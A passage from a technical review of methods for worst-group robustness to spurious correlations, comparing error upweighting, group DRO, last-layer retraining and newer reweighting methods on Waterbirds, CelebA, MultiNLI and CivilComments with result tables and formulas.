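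| Waterbirds group | Share of training data | Share of error set | Share after repeating errors 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% | 21% |

More than half of the error set comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds are the rarer class. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set are blond women, also a majority group within a rare class. The error set therefore captures examples from rare classes as well as from rare groups.

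Repeating the errors still brings the training data much closer to group balance. With a factor of 50, the share of waterbirds among images with a land background would rise from 1.6% to 40%, and the share among images with a water background would fall from 85% to 68%. The background would then be a much weaker predictor of the type of bird.

Two further experiments support the view that the method works by approximately balancing the groups. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The mix of groups therefore mattered much more than the particular images. The small gain on MultiNLI also fits this view, since the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set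 as in the training data.

CVaR DRO also focuses on high-loss examples, but it did much worse. At every step, it selects a chosen fraction of the training examples, those with the highest loss, and minimises their average loss. On Waterbirds, the best fraction was 20%, and the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples varied widely during training, between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues recomputed their own error set during the second stage of training, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10.

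### The method still needs group labels for validation

Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are below those for ERM in the table, although that ERM was tuned by worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy also fell sharply for the other two methods that don't use group labels in training.

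The validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the usual set (119 images) gave 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but a twentieth gave 76.0%. The full set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a twentieth has only about seven, too few to tell whether a setting is good or scored well by chance.

### Other ways to infer the groups

Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains two networks at the same time. The first is deliberately biased towards easy examples. If $p$ is the probability that it assigns to the correct label, its loss is $(1-p^{\gamma})/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is $p^{\gamma}$ times that of the usual loss, so examples that the network already gets right have the most influence. The second network weights each example by

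$$W=\frac{\text{loss of biased network}}{\text{loss of biased network}+\text{loss of second network}}$$

Suppose that for a landbird on land, the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the second network gives it 0.6. The example's weight is then 0.09. A waterbird on land, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, gets a weight of 0.81. Liu and colleagues argue that updating both networks together makes training less stable than finding the errors once.

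Environment inference (Creager and colleagues, 2021) uses the errors of an ERM model to divide the training data into sets called environments, then trains a model to make predictions that hold equally well in all of them. If the background predicts the label in one environment and misleads in another, training penalizes the model for relying on it. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this method's published worst-group accuracies as 78.7% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA.

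A small set of group labels can also be used to train a classifier to recognise the spurious attribute. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) trains one on the validation set, predicts the attribute for every training example and runs group DRO on the resulting groups. In the list by Wang and colleagues, it reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO with true labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) also predicts the attribute, by comparing the training data with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions.

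### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods also use group labels from the validation set to guide training. The table compares the published worst-group accuracies of three such methods with those of older ones. The scores for upsampling by group come from the 2021 comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. Balanced last-layer retraining first trains a network by ERM, then refits only its final layer on group-balanced validation data.

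| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling by group | Training, validation | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Training, validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| Balanced last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| GSR (2025) | Validation | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| ProME (2026) | Validation | 93.1% | 89.3% | not reported | 78.7% |
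| POTER (2026) | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | not reported | 71.0% |

Methods that use group labels only from the validation set need fewer labels, but they are not always at a disadvantage. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many images of waterbirds on land as the training set. A method that fits part of its model to the validation set therefore learns from minority images that upsampling uses only to choose settings.

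**GSR.** The method in Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, learns a weight for each individual example. It trains a network on most of the training data, holds back a portion such as 10%, and then alternates between fitting the last layer to the held-back examples and adjusting their weights. The adjustment uses the influence of example $i$ on the loss of group $g$, which is the rate at which that loss changes as the example's weight increases:

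$$I_{i,g}=-\nabla L_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

The gradient $\nabla L_g$ is computed on half of the validation set, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. If the influence is negative, a larger weight on the example would lower the group's loss, so the method increases the weight. It combines the influences across groups, giving each group a share that grows exponentially with its loss, as in group DRO. The method uses the other half of the validation set to choose which version to keep. Because only the last layer changes and the loss includes an L2 penalty, the problem is convex and the formula is exact.

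Averaged over the four datasets, GSR scores 82.5%, compared with 78.4% for upsampling by group, 82.0% for group DRO and 81.5% for balanced last-layer retraining. It beats upsampling on three of the datasets and is slightly behind on CivilComments. Balanced last-layer retraining is a more direct comparison because it uses the same labels as GSR, and GSR leads it by one point. Qiao and colleagues attribute this lead to the finer control that individual weights allow. On Waterbirds, however, the two methods score the same, which fits the earlier finding that swapping images within a group made almost no difference.

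**ProME** divides the training data by how clearly each example belongs to its class. After five epochs of ordinary training on the photographs, it computes the average feature vector of each class, called its prototype. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. The half of the examples with the lower margins forms one environment, and the other half forms the second. Training then continues with a penalty on differences between the environments. Finally, Wang and colleagues refit the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data and keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

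The division can only partly separate minority examples from majority ones. In a sample of Waterbirds test images, 68% of those in the low-margin environment had a mismatched background. But the training set contains only 240 images with mismatched backgrounds, so even if the division put all of them in the low-margin half, about 90% of that half would still be majority examples.

ProME averages 87.0% over its three reported datasets, compared with 81.3% for upsampling by group and 83.8% for balanced last-layer retraining. These published scores come from different experimental set-ups, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and their controlled experiments suggest a smaller contribution from the environments. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before the last-layer refit and by 1.25 points after it. The final score was 90.7% without the penalty and 90.3%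 with it. On CivilComments, under a shorter training schedule, the versions ended within 0.34 points of one another. Most of the final performance in these experiments seems to come from what the versions share, including the balanced refit.

**POTER.** The third method addresses a weakness of relying on errors and high losses, since wrong labels also cause them. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped, about 480 labels would be wrong, compared with only 240 true minority images. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead compare the training images with a reference set of minority images from the validation data.

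Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here, moving weight from a training image to a reference image of the same class costs the squared distance between their features, which come from a pretrained network. Solving the problem gives each training image a potential $f_i$, the rate at which the total cost rises when that image receives more weight. The new weights are

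$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=0.2$, an image whose potential is 0.4 lower than another's gets $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ times as much weight. Jo and colleagues then give the classes equal total weight, cap the largest weights and train a single network by ERM. Computing the potentials takes less than five seconds even on CelebA.

The researchers did not compare POTER with plain group balancing of the whole network, but the average weights they report suggest that POTER does something similar. On Waterbirds, POTER gives the two minority groups about 36% of the total weight, compared with 5% in the original data and 50% under group balancing. Replacing optimal transport with a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest reference images, reduced worst-group accuracy from 90.9% to 76.7%. But that version gave the minority groups only about 9% of the weight, so the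 drop may come from their smaller share and not from a worse choice of individual images.

The purpose of individual weights is clearer when labels are wrong. If researchers assigned groups by the flipped labels, the 10% noise would put about 350 landbirds in the group "waterbirds on land", alongside only about 50 true members. Group balancing would then give a quarter of the total weight to a group that was 87% mislabelled. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as label noise increases. Jo and colleagues took the Just Train Twice figures from an earlier study.

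| Wrong training labels | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 56.5% | 72.9% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 54.3% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 52.2% | 85.3% |

POTER had correct labels for its reference images in these experiments. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels and left the training labels unchanged, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 82.5%.

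## Retraining only the last layer

The balanced refit at the end of ProME is also a standalone method called deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that weights them. If an ERM network has features for both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight, changing the last layer should be enough to correct this.

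### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set, without balancing or group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others, and run the validation images through them once to get their features.
3. Keep every example from the smallest validation group and the same number of random examples from each other group.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the features of this subset by logistic regression, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
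5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and average the weights.

For features $z_i$ and labels $y_i=\pm1$, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

On Waterbirds, each subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images, and each image has 2,048 features, so the new layer could probably fit every example. The penalty limits this by setting many weights to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from about 85% for a single fit to 88.6%.

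The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set, choose $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the whole set.

### Scores and cost

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1) | 92.9% (94.2) | 91.4% (93.5) |
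| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3) | 88.3% (91.3) | 88.9% (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8) | 74.7% (82.1) | 77.7% (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1) | 70.1% (87.2) | 69.9% (88.9) |

Deep feature reweighting matches group DRO to within sampling error on three datasets, and on MultiNLI it achieves three quarters of group DRO's gain over ERM. Like group DRO, it lowers average accuracy, by 4 to 5 points on every dataset except MultiNLI.

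The refit trains the last layer on the validation images, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried refitting on a balanced subset of the training data.

| Network trained on | Last layer refitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | Balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| All groups | Balanced validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
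| Majority groups only | No refit | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| Majority groups only | Balanced training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Refitting on training data worked less well and barely improved on ERM for CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the network has already fitted the minority training examples, so their features no longer resemble those of new minority examples. The last row supports this explanation. When they kept the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only for the refit, accuracy on CelebA rose from 80.7% to 89.0%, about the same as group DRO with the same data and labels.

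Retraining the last layer takes little compute because the network computes the features only once. With the features of 1.2 million images saved, Kirichenko and colleagues could fit a new layer in minutes on a single graphics processor. Tuning group DRO, by contrast, requires training the whole network repeatedly.

The first stage also needs little tuning. Across eight settings on Waterbirds, the ERM network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after the refit it was always between 88.0% and 93.1%.

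### Evidence that ERM learns the core feature

Retraining the last layer of a network trained without any minority examples raised its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 8.4% to 66.5%. Retraining did not change the features, so they must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise toxicity in every group.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested this by removing the background from Waterbirds test images. An ERM network scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with plain grey ones. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94.0% with grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the grey test images, so training with misleading backgrounds had only slightly reduced the other networks' ability to recognise birds.

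The network's output for a complete image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This explains how a network can encode a lot of information about the bird and still misclassify it, because strong evidence from the background can outweigh the evidence from the bird. When the task was to classify the background instead, the bird became the misleading feature, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with birds in the images and 93.1% without them.

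Pretraining accounts for part of these results. The Waterbirds and CelebA networks were pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the CivilComments network was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. Refitting a network trained on Waterbirds from random weights gave only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0%.

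The harder test uses the stacked images from the work on simplicity bias, with no pretraining. The upper half of each image shows a 0 or a 1, which is the spurious attribute, and the lower half determines the label. When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer almost matched a network trained on the lower half alone. When they always agreed, worst-group accuracy was 0% before retraining. Retraining raised it to a high level if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

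But high accuracy after a refit doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature from its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the upper digit alone and then refitted its last layer on the complete images. Its general-purpose features for shapes were enough to reach 92.5% accuracy when the lower half was a digit and 92.1% when it was clothing. The network trained on perfectly correlated images did clearly better than this control only for pairs of digits, where it reached 99%.

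These experiments suggest that ERM's main problem is giving the core feature too little weight, rather than failing to learn it, when the training data include some counterexamples. But the network may not learn the core feature well enough for a refit to work if the correlation is perfect and the core feature is much more complicated than the spurious one.

### Where the gain from robust training comes from

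If ERM already learns good features, group DRO's advantage may come from the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tested this by training networks with different methods and then refitting the last layer of each in the same way. A method that had learned better core features should still perform better after the refit.

On Waterbirds, the refit raised ERM's score from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's fell slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%. The study also covered reweighting by class and by group, and added satellite images and chest X-rays to the four standard benchmarks. After the refit, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. Nearly all of these methods' benefit therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features.

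Architecture and pretraining had larger effects. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, a more modern image network, ERM followed by a refit reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy after the refit rose linearly with ordinary test accuracy, so more accurate networks also had better core features. Strong regularisation, which group DRO needs in long training runs, did not significantly improve the features on most of the benchmarks.

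For someone with a group-labelled validation set, this is a strong argument for spending effort on a better pretrained network instead of a robust training method. It does not rule out that the training method can affect features, because all the methods in the study start from the same pretrained networks and may not have changed them much.

### Using fewer group labels

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) asked whether they could retrain the last layer without group labels. Their simplest version balances the held-out data by class. They used half of the validation set for retraining and compared three methods.

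| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (coarse) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Class-balanced refit | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Group-balanced refit | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Group sizes explain much of this pattern. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and the two refits score the same, as expected. In CelebA, class balancing leaves blond men rare, and the class-balanced refit falls 13 points behind. In MultiNLI, the classes are already equal in size, so class balancing has no imbalance to correct.

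LaBonte and colleagues split the training data at random, trained a network on one part and refitted its last layer on the other, balancing by class. This beat class-balanced ERM on all of the data by up to 17 points. They called it a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels. The result is more surprising because both parts had the same group imbalance.

They also proposed retraining the last layer on the held-out examples where the ERM network disagrees with a copy saved earlier in training. This method needs as few as 20 held-out class labels and reached 83.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, ten points more than the class-balanced refit. It still uses a small group-labelled set to choose its settings.

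Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the ERM network's own mistakes. It refits the last layer on held-out training data and weights each example by

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class and $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label. A higher $\gamma$ puts more weight on examples that the network gets wrong. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for waterbirds on land, and $\gamma=4$. Each waterbird on land then counts $e^{2.6}\approx13$ times as much as one on water. With the proportions of the training set, the waterbirds on land would rise from 5% to about 42% of their class's weight. At $\gamma=0$, the method is the same as upweighting by class.

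### When the group labels are wrong

Balancing a held-out set by group relies on correct labels. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation of Domains* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues addressed wrong attribute labels.

In CelebA, a small share of wrong sex labels is enough to undermine group balancing. The validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. If 5% of the sex labels were wrong at random, about 144 women would join 173 true members in the group labelled "blond men", making up 45% of that group. Balancing with these labels would leave 36% of the men and 59% of the women blond, compared with 50% of each with correct labels, so a model could again use sex as a shortcut for predicting hair colour.

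The same error rate would do almost no harm on Waterbirds, because the validation groups within each class are equal in size, so mistakes in the two directions cancel out. Testing only on Waterbirds would therefore make the refit look more tolerant of wrong attribute labels than it would be with a realistic, skewed held-out set.

### Coloured patches in skin images

A classifier can improve in worst-group accuracy and still use the spurious attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) raised this objection in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch attached to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they digitally added patches to 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set.

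| Group | ERM | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a rise from 64.4% to 85.8% in accuracy on the group that was worst under ERM. Worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

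They then looked at which parts of an image activated individual neurons in the feature layer. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and the refit often gave the patch neurons a weight of zero. Other neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The refit kept some of these mixed neurons, and some maps of the regions that influenced the classifier still included the patch.

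A linear layer can sometimes remove the spurious part of a mixed neuron. If one neuron measures lesion plus patch and another measures only the patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. But this works only if the refit keeps the second neuron, and subtraction can't recover lesion information that a neuron no longer carries. Keeping a mixed neuron is therefore a reason to suspect that the prediction depends on the patch, but doesn't prove it.

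The accuracies suggest a different problem. After the refit, the classifier was more accurate on images with a patch than on those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. If it had simply treated a patch as evidence for "benign", it would have been less accurate on malignant lesions with a patch. The digitally added patches may look different from the real ones, which would let the new layer tell them apart. The refit would then have taught the classifier a shortcut that exists only in the edited images.

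Le and colleagues acknowledge that their activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues' original experiments support the general point with a more direct measure. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, then changed the backgrounds of test images. The prediction stayed the same for 92.4% of images, up from 87.5% without retraining, so the background still affected some predictions.

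A related test used images whose shape suggested one category and texture another. Refitting only the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting can therefore substantially reduce reliance on a shortcut, but learning new features can reduce it much further.

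### Why the refit works

The gain in worst-group accuracy from last-layer retraining was hard to explain because the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

The first explanation relied on neural collapse, which can occur during long training and shrinks the features of all the examples in a class towards a single point. That point would lie close to the majority group, which would bias the last layer. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining the layer on them could find a better boundary, perhaps the maximum-margin one.

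To check for collapse, the researchers compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between them:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac1k\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{+}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, the two matrices are the within-class and between-class covariances, and $+$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring this measure to zero. It did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training, and its values on the training and held-out data were similar.

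The evidence did not support the second part either. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

The remaining, simpler explanation is that a refit helps when the held-out set is more balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the two stages, while holding the total amount of data constant. The refit clearly beat ERM only when its data were more balanced than the network's training data, and did worse when they were less balanced. The pattern held for a transformer network on the two image datasets.

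They repeated the test with the benchmarks' ordinary group proportions. Without class balancing at either stage, the refit was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets. Two choices in the 2023 comparison explain most of the free lunch. On CelebA and CivilComments, it had used upsampling by class for ERM, which does badly there in long training runs, so the refit started from a weak baseline. On Waterbirds, it had used the validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set.

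Balance does not fully explain the results. In three combinations of balancing methods, the refit beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation. Some of these leads could be due to chance, since there were dozens of combinations with three runs each. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mixture for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more weight. This would also help explain group DRO's lead on that dataset.

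### Balancing with better features

Refitting the last layer helps largely because it applies group balancing to a small part of the network. As Hill and colleagues argue, class-balanced retraining and automatic feature reweighting do the same thing indirectly, by giving more weight to rare or hard groups.

In other experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an entire ImageNet network only on the balanced validation subset, which helps separate the effect of balanced data from that of the frozen features.

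| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the full training set | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Whole network on the balanced validation subset | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| ERM on the full training set, then a balanced refit | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Balanced data alone produced most of the gain over ERM, even with only about 530 images on Waterbirds. Using features from the full training set added about four more points. Refitting only the last layer avoids the main drawback of subsampling because the discarded majority examples have already helped train the features.

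Retraining only the last layer also avoids some of the instability of balancing a whole network. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced refit could recover the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network even when the first stage had used a poor balancing method. On CelebA, it repaired a network that upweighting had made much worse. How the refit is balanced can still matter. Kirichenko and colleagues reached only 67.7% on CelebA when they upsampled the validation groups instead of subsampling them, while LaBonte and colleagues reached 87.0% with upsampling and a different training procedure.

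Retraining the last layer works only if the first stage has learned a usable core feature. Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory of why ERM learns core features when a shortcut is available, so it is hard to predict whether retraining the last layer will be enough on a new dataset.

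## The 2021 comparison of balancing with robust training

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from researchers testing their own method against an ERM baseline they tuned themselves. Idrissi and colleagues instead tuned simple balancing and robust training with the same procedure. They concluded that balancing is competitive with more complicated methods, trains faster and adds no settings to tune. Later papers usually date the work to 2022, when it appeared in conference proceedings.

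### One tuning procedure for seven methods

The comparison covered ERM, Just Train Twice, group DRO, and upsampling and subsampling by class and by group. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For images, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and for text they fine-tuned BERT. They followed the same steps for each method and dataset:

1. Draw 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method.
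2. Train each combination five times with different random seeds.
3. Choose the combination and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.
4. Report the mean and standard deviation of worst-group test accuracy over the five runs.

This adds up to 7,000 training runs, each lasting 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets.

Every method got the same number of trials, but some were searched less thoroughly than others. ERM and balancing had 105 possible combinations of settings on images, so 50 draws could cover nearly half. Just Train Twice had two more settings and 1,890 combinations, so 50 draws covered less than 3%. For group DRO, the researchers fixed the step size of the group weights at 0.1. The objective they give also leaves out the adjustment for group size that had improved group DRO's Waterbirds score in 2019.

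### Results

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets. The last column leaves out MultiNLI.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 (3.7) | 85.5 (1.0) | 67.6 (1.2) | 61.3 (2.0) | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 (7.7) | 85.6 (0.2) | 67.5 (1.9) | 67.8 (1.6) | 74.1 | 76.3 |
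| Upsampling by class | 82.9 (2.2) | 86.1 (0.7) | 68.0 (1.9) | 67.5 (0.6) | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| Subsampling by class | 79.9 (3.3) | 82.4 (1.7) | 64.9 (1.4) | 51.2 (3.0) | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Upsampling by group | 84.3 (1.8) | 87.6 (1.6) | 69.6 (1.0) | 72.0 (1.9) | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 (2.3) | 89.1 (1.1) | 68.9 (0.8) | 71.8 (1.4) | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 (1.1) | 87.1 (3.4) | 78.0 (0.7) | 69.9 (1.2) | 80.5 | 81.3 |

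Group DRO has the highest average, 2.1 points above upsampling by group. Its lead on MultiNLI is 8.4 points, and a quarter of that is 2.1, so this one dataset accounts for the whole difference. On the other three, the averages are

$$\text{group DRO: }\frac{86.9+87.1+69.9}{3}=81.3,\qquad \text{upsampling: }\frac{84.3+87.6+72.0}{3}=81.3,\qquad \text{subsampling: }\frac{85.6+89.1+71.8}{3}=82.2$$

Idrissi and colleagues divided the methods into those that use group labels in training and those that don't, and tested for differences within each set. They used the Alexander–Govern test, which compares several means with unequal variances, at the 5% level. Only two methods differed significantly from the others in their set. Group DRO did better on MultiNLI, and subsampling by class did worse on CivilComments.

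Among the methods without group labels in training, upsampling by class had the highest average, about two points above Just Train Twice. But it was sensitive to its settings, and its five best combinations ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% on CivilComments. For each of the three methods that used group labels in training, the five best combinations were within 2.7 points of one another on every dataset.

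### Why balancing did little on MultiNLI

Balancing by group improved on ERM by at most two points on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the correlation in this dataset is too mild to justify so strong a method. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the network needs other features. Balancing removes the correlation completely, but subsampling discards most of the data to achieve this. Idrissi and colleagues argue that upsampling has a similar effect when training stops after a few epochs. Group DRO can respond more flexibly because its weights depend on the losses.

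They give one example, which they describe as cherry-picked. It illustrates this explanation but does not test it. In the first sentence of the pair, the narrator remembers who brought Cynthia her coffee, and in the second, the narrator forgets who prepared it. Group DRO correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, apparently because of the word "remembering", while the two group-balanced models got it wrong.

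The published settings allow a rough estimate of how many distinct examples upsampling used. Its best run on MultiNLI lasted two epochs, or about 412,000 draws, spread evenly over six groups. The network saw about 141,000 different pairs in that run, compared with the 9,126 that subsampling by group keeps. Yet upsampling scored only 0.7 points higher, so a shortage of distinct examples is unlikely to have limited its score. The run also repeated each entailment pair with negation about 45 times, so overfitting to the small groups is another plausible reason that upsampling did not score higher.

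Equal weights may also be the wrong weights for MultiNLI, as Hill and colleagues' results suggest. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) analysed how robust optimisation relates to ordinary training on suitably weighted data. Training on MultiNLI from the start with group DRO's final weights would test this explanation directly, but the 2021 comparison did not include such a test. Qiao and colleagues' learned example weights did as well as group DRO on MultiNLI, which offers some indirect support.

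Group DRO also scored highly in other studies. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar result in 2019, and group DRO was the best method on MultiNLI in the evaluation by Bell and colleagues, with 75.6%. But the low value of Bell and colleagues' statistic $K$ on MultiNLI suggests that group DRO may be better at handling groups of unequal difficulty, a different problem from reliance on a shortcut.

### The poor results of subsampling by class

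Subsampling by class scored below ERM on three datasets and about the same on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it and suggest that it may leave out the rarest examples. They did not test this, and the group counts contradict it.

LaBonte and colleagues later traced the Waterbirds result to the loss of images of landbirds on water. But they found that subsampling by class worked best on CelebA, so the advice against it is too general.

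The result on CivilComments is harder to explain. Upsampling by class scored 67.5% and subsampling by class scored 51.2%, although both give the network the same mix of groups. Having less data cannot fully explain the gap, since subsampling by group keeps even fewer comments and scored 71.8%. Part of the gap may be due to luck in the hyperparameter search. The fifth-best combination for upsampling by class scored only 52.6%, so the two methods would have looked much alike if the search had missed the few good combinations.

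### Group labels matter most for choosing the model

All the results above depend on group labels in the validation set. Idrissi and colleagues repeated model selection using average validation accuracy instead. Separately, they still selected by worst-group accuracy but considered only weakly regularised models, those with the smallest weight decay and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets, with the change from the main results in brackets.

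| Method | Main result | Selected by average accuracy | Weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 (−15.6) | 64.1 (−9.4) | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 (−19.7) | 64.2 (−9.9) | 74 |
| Upsampling by class | 76.2 | 63.1 (−13.1) | 69.7 (−6.5) | 39 |
| Subsampling by class | 69.6 | 45.2 (−24.4) | 61.1 (−8.5) | 19 |
| Upsampling by group | 78.4 | 61.2 (−17.2) | 66.4 (−12.0) | 33 |
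| Subsampling by group | 78.8 | 68.4 (−10.4) | 77.3 (−1.5) | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 (−14.9) | 70.2 (−10.3) | 39 |

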